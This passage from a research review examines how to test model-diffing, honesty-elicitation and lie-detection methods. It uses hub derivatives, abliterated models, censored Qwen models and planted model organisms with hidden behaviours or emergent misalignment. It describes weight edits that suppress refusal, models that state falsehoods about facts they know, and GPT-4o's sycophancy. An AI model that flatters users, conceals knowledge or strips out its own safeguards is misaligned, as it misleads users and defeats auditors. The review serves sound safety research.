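The atlas paper also reports that fewer than 30% of models have a named parent and fewer than 15% have a reported accuracy. Even a named parent may be wrong. In the 2024 study, many model cards listed only the root model, such as the original Llama, and left out the fine-tunes in between. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones identified the true parent, which amounts to at most about a fifth of all the models they analyzed.

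### Rebuilding family trees from weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen also developed a way to reconstruct family trees without cards. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so a child should be closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. For two fully fine-tuned models u and v with L layers, they calculate:

distance(u, v) = (1/L) Σ |uₗ − vₗ|

Here uₗ and vₗ are the weights of layer l, and |uₗ − vₗ| is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.

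Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, the method uses kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

In this formula, w is a weight and μ is the average weight in the layer. A layer with four weights of 1 and four of −1 has a kurtosis of 1. If six of the eight weights are instead 0 and the other two are 2 and −2, the spread is the same but the kurtosis is 4. The researchers found that kurtosis tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so of two fine-tuned relatives, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that connects all the models at the lowest total distance, with a penalty for links whose direction conflicts with these trends.

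The team tested this on groups of 105 image models, each containing five separate family trees. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy ranged from 83% when a group mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning to 100% when all its models used LoRA with varying ranks. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got every link right except one, where it identified a sibling as a parent.

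The method required the number of trees and whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning as inputs, and these tests didn't include language models. Comparing public weights also can't identify a parent that nobody uploaded. A tester could still use weight distance as a quick check on a declared parent. If a model card names a base model but the weights are much closer to the chat version, the card probably omits a generation.

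Knowing a model's parent also isn't enough to determine the model's training data or behavior. Horwitz and colleagues propose estimating missing properties from a model's relatives, and report that averaging the scores of nearby models predicted performance on a truthfulness benchmark surprisingly well. Such estimates may help someone searching for a model, but a tester shouldn't treat them as ground truth, because a method would then be penalized for detecting that a model differs from its relatives.

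### Confounds in hub models

**Mislabeled parents.** Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on role-play, and someone else fine-tunes the result on medical questions but lists the original base model as the parent. A tester who compares the medical model with that base model will see the effects of both datasets. If the answer key covers only the medical data, the tester will count a diffing method's correct report of more role-play as a false alarm.

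**Merged models.** A merged model is not itself trained, so it has no training dataset of its own. To find out how some of a parent's training data affected the merged model, a tester would have to retrain that parent without the data and repeat the merge. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen correctly identified both parents of merged image models, but only in a small preliminary experiment with three base models. Merges are fairly rare on the hub overall. According to the atlas paper, they are about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models, and merged language models tend to have more popular descendants than their unmerged siblings. A tester who picks well-known language models could therefore end up with quite a few merges.

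**Unknown data mixtures.** An uploader who links to a public dataset may have used only part of it, filtered it or added private examples. If a text appears in the linked dataset, the model probably trained on it, but the text's absence is only weak evidence that the model did not.

People choose which models to upload, and presumably upload fewer from failed runs. Testers then choose the ones with a declared parent model and a usable model card. The remaining models are probably more carefully made than most. They may also be less independent than their number suggests, since many people follow the same published recipe for fine-tuning a popular model. Testing a method on 100 such models may therefore amount to repeating much the same test.

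Some hub models avoid several of these problems. An adapter file contains the weight change itself, so a tester with the right base model knows exactly how the weights changed. A quantized copy usually involves no new training, which makes it a good negative control. If a diffing method reports that the copy has a new political bias, the finding is most likely a false alarm. When a fine-tune has a linked dataset and recorded settings, the tester can repeat the training and check whether the new model behaves like the published one.

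### Models edited to refuse less

Abliterated models are a common kind of derivative. Their makers change the weights directly to suppress a component of the activations associated with refusal, so that the model refuses fewer requests. An abliterated model resembles a knockout, except that its maker removes something from the finished model rather than from its training.

A tester knows unusually precisely how the edit changed the weights. If the maker did nothing else, the original and edited models differ only in the suppressed component, and a method that compares weights should find that difference. The effects on behavior are much less certain. The model should refuse less, but the same component may also contribute to caution, honesty or tone, and the tester can't tell from the maker's intention which of these will change.

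Casademunt and colleagues measured some of these side effects. They tested public abliterated versions of two Qwen3 models on questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors:

| Measure | Qwen3 32B | Abliterated 32B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Abliterated 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6.4% | 0.8% | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Responses with a false claim | 36.6% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 57.8% |
| Reference facts mentioned | 44.9% | 61.2% | 14.1% | 24.5% |

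Refusals almost disappeared in both models after the edit, but false claims became rarer in the larger model and more common in the smaller one. If the percentages cover all responses, the share of the smaller model's answers, excluding refusals, that contained a false claim rose only from 55% to 58%. Most of the increase would then come from questions it used to refuse and now answers with false claims about as often as the rest, so it may not have become less honest. The larger model did change, with the same share falling from 39% to 24%.

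The edit may not have caused this improvement, because the maker of these models had also lightly fine-tuned them to repair any damage. In a separate experiment, Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset could by itself make a censored model more truthful. Fine-tuning on the same questions with responses from DeepSeek had the opposite effect. The repair data could therefore have made the models either more or less honest. The extra training also changes weights outside the suppressed component, which makes the only exact part of the ground truth less precise. Separating the two effects would require one model with only the edit and another with only the fine-tuning.

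A label such as "uncensored" on a model hub is also not reliable ground truth. Casademunt and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that others had "decensored" still gave refusals in line with Chinese government positions.

### Known censorship, unknown training

The behavior of the censored models themselves, by contrast, is well measured, but their developers haven't published the training that caused it. Casademunt and colleagues used these models to test methods for getting a model to answer truthfully (honesty elicitation) and for classifying its answers as true or false (lie detection). Both kinds of test need a model that gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. Researchers usually plant this behavior in a model for testing, but Qwen's developers had already trained it into a product.

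The team had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The team kept 100 of the lowest-scoring questions, 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for the final test. Refusals received a middle score, so the selection favored questions the model answers falsely over ones it always refuses. The researchers note that abliteration would probably have done best on a test made of refused questions.

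To get reference facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that answers these questions freely. They split the answers into separate claims, merged duplicates and kept only claims that appeared at least three times. Gemini 3 Flash, a different company's model, then checked the claims. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. Gemini also scored each of the tested models' responses for honesty from 0 to 100 and recorded which facts the response mentioned or contradicted.

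### How the team inferred hidden knowledge

The Qwen models sometimes answered correctly, which is the main evidence that their false answers weren't simply due to a lack of knowledge. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, Qwen3 32B usually gave false information but occasionally described the restrictions accurately.

The evidence is stronger when the researchers pool ten responses to each question. In its normal responses, the 8B model stated 26% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. After fine-tuning on general honesty data unrelated to China, that figure rose to 73%. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught it these facts, so it must have known many of them already. Honesty data written by the censored models also generally worked better than data from Western models, so distillation is an unlikely explanation.

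For the other 27% of the facts, the test can't distinguish ignorance from successful concealment. Casademunt and colleagues face the same uncertainty when they compare the two models, since the 8B model's lower scores could reflect stronger censorship or less knowledge. An answer key should therefore mark a statement that contradicts a fact as "false" and call it a lie only if the model has shown elsewhere that it has learned the fact.

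### Results for honesty and lie detection

Three approaches to honesty elicitation worked best overall:

| Condition | 32B honesty score | 32B responses with a false claim | 8B honesty score | 8B responses with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Text completion without the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
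| Fine-tuning on general honesty data | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

No method eliminated false claims, and the best method differed between the two models. The two approaches that don't involve training also worked on much larger models. Completion without the chat format raised the honesty score from 15.3 to 82.6 for a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 27.1 to 75.6 for Qwen3.5-397B.

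The successful methods may not have made the models more honest generally. Adding random chat conversations to the prompt also improved the scores, though the truthful answers worked better. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods work partly by making it harder for the model to withhold information. Some techniques that had succeeded on planted models did poorly here. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation lowered the 32B model's honesty score to 37.9, and a sparse autoencoder revealed little that wasn't obvious from the text itself.

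The researchers scored lie detection by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful responses a method flags and the share of truthful ones it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 50%. When they prompted Qwen3 32B to judge its own responses as if another model had written them, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3%.

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
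|---|---|---|
| The model judges the response as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model says whether its last response was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A simple classifier trained on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the response | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The wording of the question made a big difference. When asked about its own last response, the 8B model did worse than guessing, because it labeled truthful responses inaccurate more often than untruthful ones. The activation classifier was trained only on unrelated statements, so its results suggest that the models represent something about truth even when they answer falsely.

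These scores probably overstate how easy lie detection would be in practice, because the team left out responses on which its measures of honesty disagreed. A real auditor couldn't discard such ambiguous cases.

### When another model supplies the facts

The team extracted its facts from answers written by GPT-4.1-mini, so that model's high scores partly measure agreement with itself. These scores are a useful reference point, but not an independent estimate of the best possible result. The same applies to the model's performance as a lie detector, because the labels for truthful and untruthful responses depend on those facts.

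Requiring a claim to appear three times removes one-off inventions, but a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini makes consistently would remain. Gemini may catch some of these mistakes but share others, since the two models probably learned from many of the same English-language sources. A censored model also gets no credit for stating a true fact that GPT-4.1-mini never mentioned.

Some entries are also much easier to verify than others. One states that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996, which anyone can look up. Another states that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station further entrenched public suspicion. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about causes and public opinion. People could check a sample of the facts against published sources to see how much these problems matter. Testers could also report results separately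 for dates, names and other claims that leave little room for interpretation.

The share of facts mentioned also depends on response length. A short, accurate answer can't include 17 facts, and completion without the chat format produced notably longer text than the similar techniques the team tried. The honesty score and the share of responses with a false claim are therefore better for comparing methods.

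These models would be unsuitable for testing training-data attribution even with a perfect list of facts, because nobody outside the companies knows which examples caused them to censor.

### Developers' explanations of their own models

Developers sometimes publish a partial explanation of what went wrong in a model whose data they keep private. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

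OpenAI later gave a similar account of why its models had started mentioning goblins unprompted. It traced the habit largely to rewards that favored metaphors about such creatures, which it had used to train a "nerdy" personality option.

Outsiders can check the behavior more easily than the cause. Users saved many of GPT-4o's sycophantic responses, but nobody outside OpenAI can run new tests on the withdrawn version. Anyone with access to successive models can count how often each one mentions goblins. If OpenAI's explanation is right, models trained with that reward should mention them most often, particularly with the nerdy personality turned on.

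Researchers can also test whether the proposed cause is plausible by training an open model with and without a similar reward. Goodfire has already produced a similar habit in its planted goblin model by altering a small part of the post-training data. Such experiments can show that this kind of training is enough to produce the habit, but not that it did so in OpenAI's models. Only OpenAI could retrain those models without the suspect reward and compare the results. Until a developer publishes that comparison, its explanation is a well-informed hypothesis, and testers shouldn't mark an attribution method wrong because its results differ from that explanation.

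## Planted and naturally trained models tested side by side

Planting a behavior removes most of the doubt about its cause, but methods that work on planted models may fail on ordinary ones. Rosser and Lee's attribution methods, for example, passed a planted test and then mostly failed on ordinary SFT. Two studies examine this problem. One applies the same method to planted models and ordinary chat models, and the other plants the same behavior in seven ways to see how much the choice of planting method matters.

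### Traces on unrelated text

The first study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens. Minder and colleagues run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtract one set of middle-layer activations from the other and average over the samples:

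δⱼ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before), at token j

The web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference means the model has picked up a bias that it carries into other subjects. The researchers read this difference in two ways.

To turn δ into words, the researchers insert a scaled copy of it into the model's activations at the end of a short artificial prompt and record which tokens the model predicts next. For a small model trained on false facts about cakes, the top prediction was "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of planted behavior and the model.

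Steering adds δ, at the largest scale that keeps the text coherent, to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it responds to unrelated requests. When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

To measure how useful these readings are, Minder and colleagues gave them to their investigator, a GPT-5 agent. Other agents received only ordinary responses to the same prompts and could ask the models up to 50 questions. Each of the 33 test models had planted false facts, emergent misalignment, a secret word to hide in a guessing game, or a preference for cats learned from number lists. An agent had to get the broad subject right to earn a grade of 2 out of 5, and had to give specific details to earn a 4.

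| Agent | Grade of 2 or higher | Grade of 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The 1% can't be a share of 33 models, so it is presumably a share of individual runs. If so, the paper's claim of a more than thirtyfold advantage on details depends on one or two successes by the chat-only agent. The advantage on the broad subject is much better supported.

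The team's explanation is overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a constant push toward that subject lowers the training loss. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the same part from the original model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

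The trace is also strong enough to be usable in a harder comparison. When the team compared fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts, but the agent did about as well as before.

Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data weakened the trace. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web pages. Even 4,000 pages reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 pages the agents' average grades never exceeded 2. The false beliefs were also weaker, particularly in Llama 3.2 1B. Slocum and colleagues trained their cake model on equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, so it may be harder to read than the unmixed versions in this study.

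### No clear trace of chat training

In an appendix, Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary chat training, using the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither the predicted tokens nor the steered text showed a clear trace of that training. The exception was one token position in Qwen3, where a language-model grader counted seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", as relevant to chat training.

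Because the post-training data for these models is private, the team used Ai2's SFT mixture for OLMo 2 as a public stand-in and gave the grader only a generic description of chat training. This weakens the negative result. Few single words point to chat training as obviously as "culinary" points to training on cakes. Steering can also do little to make a chat model's responses more like chat data, because they already resemble it.

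Chat training does leave other interpretable changes, such as the chat-specific features identified in Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder. Those features respond to particular inputs, so they might not show up as a constant shift on random web text. Repeating the Activation Difference Lens test on OLMo 2's base and SFT checkpoints would at least remove the uncertainty about the training data.

The team also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret biomedical, food and remote-sensing images. Each had a definite subject, but nobody had planted it to test interpretability methods, and the training examples were more varied than those of the planted models. The trace almost disappeared, although steering still showed a little of it. An agent with the readings and no questions clearly beat a chat-only agent with 50 questions, but an agent with the readings and five questions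 did no better than the chat-only agents. None of the agents could send images, so they couldn't test these models properly. The results suggest that how readable the trace is depends on how narrow the training data is, not only on whether someone planted the behavior.

### The same quirk planted seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the method of planting matters. The version that Szablewski and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference covered 54 planted models. The current version covers 61, plus the 96 distilled students. The models are based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and each has one of three quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations.

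The most realistic of the seven training methods is integrated DPO. Instead of adding a separate round of training to a finished model, Szablewski and colleagues go back to OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint and repeat Ai2's DPO stage with a small part of the preference data changed:

- For Italian food, they took existing pairs about food and had a language model rewrite the preferred responses to favor Italian dishes. This changed about 1.2% of the data.
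- For submarines, they took pairs from other datasets and added a mention of submarines to each preferred response. The original preferred response became the rejected one. These pairs made up 1.8% of the data.
- For cakes, they generated new pairs in which the two responses differed only in one false fact. These made up about 2.4%.

The other six methods start from the finished chat model. They use DPO, SFT on example responses, or SFT on synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

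A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to interpret for that reason alone. The team therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The OLMo 2 models showed their quirks in roughly 23% to 31% of responses to relevant prompts for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food, and 75% to 81% for submarines, compared with 3%, 3% and 21% before planting. The main results exclude the OLMo models trained on synthetic documents about submarines, because an investigator could often guess their quirk from ordinary responses to unrelated prompts.

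The study uses four interpretability methods, all based on differences in activations. Steering works much as in the earlier study. The activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, directly to the difference. The Jacobian lens also corrects for how representations change between layers. It replaced sparse autoencoders, which the team had used in the 54-model version but moved to an appendix because only one of 12 models scored above the noise on the main measure.

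Models trained with integrated DPO were generally the hardest to read. An investigator reading the activation oracle's descriptions identified their quirks 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the trained models. By this measure and by steering, the integrated model was essentially the hardest or second hardest to read for every quirk on both base models. The investigator's success rate was also low for the distilled students, averaging 16.3% overall and 6% for those whose teachers had gone through separate DPO.

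The ranking of the other training methods changed from quirk to quirk. The table shows how much probability the logit lens gave to quirk-related tokens in the OLMo 2 models, at whichever of three layers gave the highest value:

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Separate DPO | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Separate DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
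| SFT on responses | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| SFT on responses, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| SFT on documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |
| SFT on documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.1% | Left out |

SFT on example responses produced by far the most readable submarine model but some of the least readable cake models. However, many of the small values are within the noise. Szablewski and colleagues describe the integrated Italian-food model as an exception to the general pattern, but its 2.4% comes from a layer where they report no readings above the noise for this quirk.

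Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders had little effect on the results. Changing the source of the data had a larger effect. Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were less readable than those trained on examples adapted from existing datasets, even when both mentioned submarines at similar rates.

### Why mixing helped in one study and not the other

Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make these models harder to interpret. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a clear reduction with far less unrelated data.

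Matching the quirk rates may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier study, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, which could have made the trace fainter. Szablewski and colleagues compensated for any weakening with more training or a higher learning rate. For the OLMo cake model with separate DPO, the unmixed run used 2,688 pairs, while the mixed run used 13,504, of which about half were on cakes, roughly two and a half times as many as in the unmixed run. Adding unrelated data while also training more on the quirk could easily leave the trace as readable as before. But the studies also used different models, datasets and interpretability methods, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

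### Planted models that behave strangely

A planted model can also be unrealistic in ways that are detectable without access to its activations. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal report on two to three weeks of work, tests three public collections of models: models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or loving assistant; AuditBench, whose models have hidden behaviors such as secret loyalties; and models with emergent misalignment.

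The researchers compared these models with their original models on general knowledge, instruction following and refusal of harmless requests. They also measured how well each model predicted web text and scored the coherence of its preferences from 0 to 1. Most of the planted models still did well on general knowledge, but almost all had much less coherent preferences. They also tended to follow instructions less well and predict web text less accurately. None came close to its original model on the full set of tests.

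The team noticed two failures when reading the responses. An AuditBench model trained to defer to users formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original Qwen3 14B. Several AuditBench models also brought up their training documents without being asked. These documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author of an unspecified book, one model answered that PRISM-4's communication style had.

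References to PRISM-4 or its fictional developer appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior as established fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all completions disclosed the behavior this way, so an auditor could probably find it just by reading 100 random completions.

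Commenters disputed parts of this. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, using a chat format that lacked the usual markers, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning. AuditBench's main results came from Llama models. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test for chat models, and that a model trained to be humorous or poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Arcadia Alignment didn't test ordinary fine-tunes, which may lose some of the same abilities, so fine-tunes from a public hub would make a useful comparison.

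The leaks are harder to dismiss, because a group of independent researchers replied that they had found similar ones in many other public planted models. Their method generates many completions and selects those to which the planted model assigns much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. The top 10 or 100 often reveal the planted behavior. A method that finds planted behavior this way may only be detecting memorized training text, which a naturally trained model with the same behavior might never repeat.

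### Reasons to keep planting

Planted models are still the only practical test for some methods. Researchers want to detect secret loyalties and deliberate underperformance on safety tests, but no open model with a full training record is known to have acquired either behavior naturally. Waiting for such a model would mean developing the detection methods only after they were needed. Planting also lets researchers study these behaviors in small models that pose little risk.

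Integrated DPO on OLMo 2 usually required training on more than 378,000 preference pairs, while Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirks in finished OLMo models with between 224 and 13,504 examples. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced emergent misalignment in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They also induced misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind. Such small training runs let researchers repeat an experiment with many variations. For example, the evidence that planting methods affect readability comes from dozens of planted models.

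Other teams can also rebuild a planted model from its recipe. Anthropic recreated an earlier model with a hidden objective by training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models. The original model's training included reinforcement learning, which is hard to set up with open tools, so the new recipe uses DPO instead.

Testers can be more certain that a method has missed something when the behavior was planted. A method that doesn't report a submarine quirk appearing in 80% of military conversations has clearly missed it, but when a method doesn't report an expected behavior in an ordinary chat model, the tester's answer key may be wrong.

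Arcadia Alignment accepts that severe planted models can give conservative estimates of how well a technique works. But narrowly trained models with readable traces are probably easier than most real cases, so success on them doesn't show that a technique will work on real cases. The distilled students are better candidates for a hard test, but nobody has shown that they are harder to read than natural cases.

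Some builders of planted models share these doubts. *Lessons from Building a Model Organism Testbed*, by the organizer of a project to create deceptive models, concludes that these models were too simple for the results to carry over even to current leading models. *On Model Organisms* suggests first deciding whether a study is about a production model, the effect of an intervention, or a model with a particular property. Planting suits the last two. Using a planted model to learn about production models requires separate evidence that the two are alike.

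### Integrated planting as a compromise

Much of integrated DPO's realism comes from removing the separate final round of narrow training. The model instead learns the quirk from a preference dataset in which at least 97% of the data is unrelated, at a stage where ordinary models also pick up unwanted habits. For example, OLMo 2's weakness to harmful requests with formatting instructions appeared during DPO.

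Some of the quirks are more realistic than others. The preference for Italian food, which was planted by rewriting existing responses, resembles a bias that a developer might fail to notice. The cake pairs are more artificial, because ordinary preference datasets rarely contain thousands of pairs whose responses differ in a single false fact. Integrated DPO also covers only one training stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. Their models are also small, and their quirks are harmless.

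Integrated planting keeps some of the certainty of other planting, because the researchers know which pairs they added or changed and can compare the result with a model trained on Ai2's original data. As with other planted models, they don't know which of those pairs were necessary or what other effects the pairs had on the model.

Part of the low readability may come from the choice of reference model. The main results compare each planted model with the checkpoint it was trained from. For a separately planted model, this is a finished chat model, so the difference contains only the extra training. For an integrated model, it is the SFT checkpoint, so the difference also contains everything else the model learned during DPO. This comparison is realistic because an auditor of an ordinary model would face the same mixture, but the other changes may obscure the quirk even if its own trace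 is just as strong. Using a model that has gone through ordinary DPO as the reference can help show whether the quirk's trace is weaker or is obscured by other changes.

Models with matching quirk rates can also differ in many other ways. A model that always repeats the false oven temperature but none of the other false facts could have the same overall rate as one that occasionally repeats all eight. One submarine model might mention submarines in passing while another devotes half its response to them. The planted models showed their quirks at slightly different rates in unrelated conversations, from 0% to 1% in the main results.

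Models with matching quirk rates may have been trained very differently. The integrated Italian-food model and the unmixed model trained on documents recommend Italian food about equally often, but the first trained on 378,301 pairs and the second on 224 examples at ten times the learning rate. Their weights could have changed in quite different ways. A stricter comparison would also match how strongly each response shows the quirk and how the models behave on other subjects. Szablewski and colleagues also suggest training each model at several quirk rates, which would show how much readability depends on the rate.

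An integrated model also allows a fairer comparison between planted and natural changes, because both come from the same DPO run. A tester could measure natural changes directly, such as more bold text or fewer refusals, and then check whether a method finds both these and the quirk. The natural changes should be about as large as the planted one. If the method consistently found the quirks but missed natural changes of similar size, differences in base model, training stage or reference model couldn't explain the result. The quirk's distinctive vocabulary still might, since "submarine" is much easier to recognize in a list of tokens than a tendency to refuse less.
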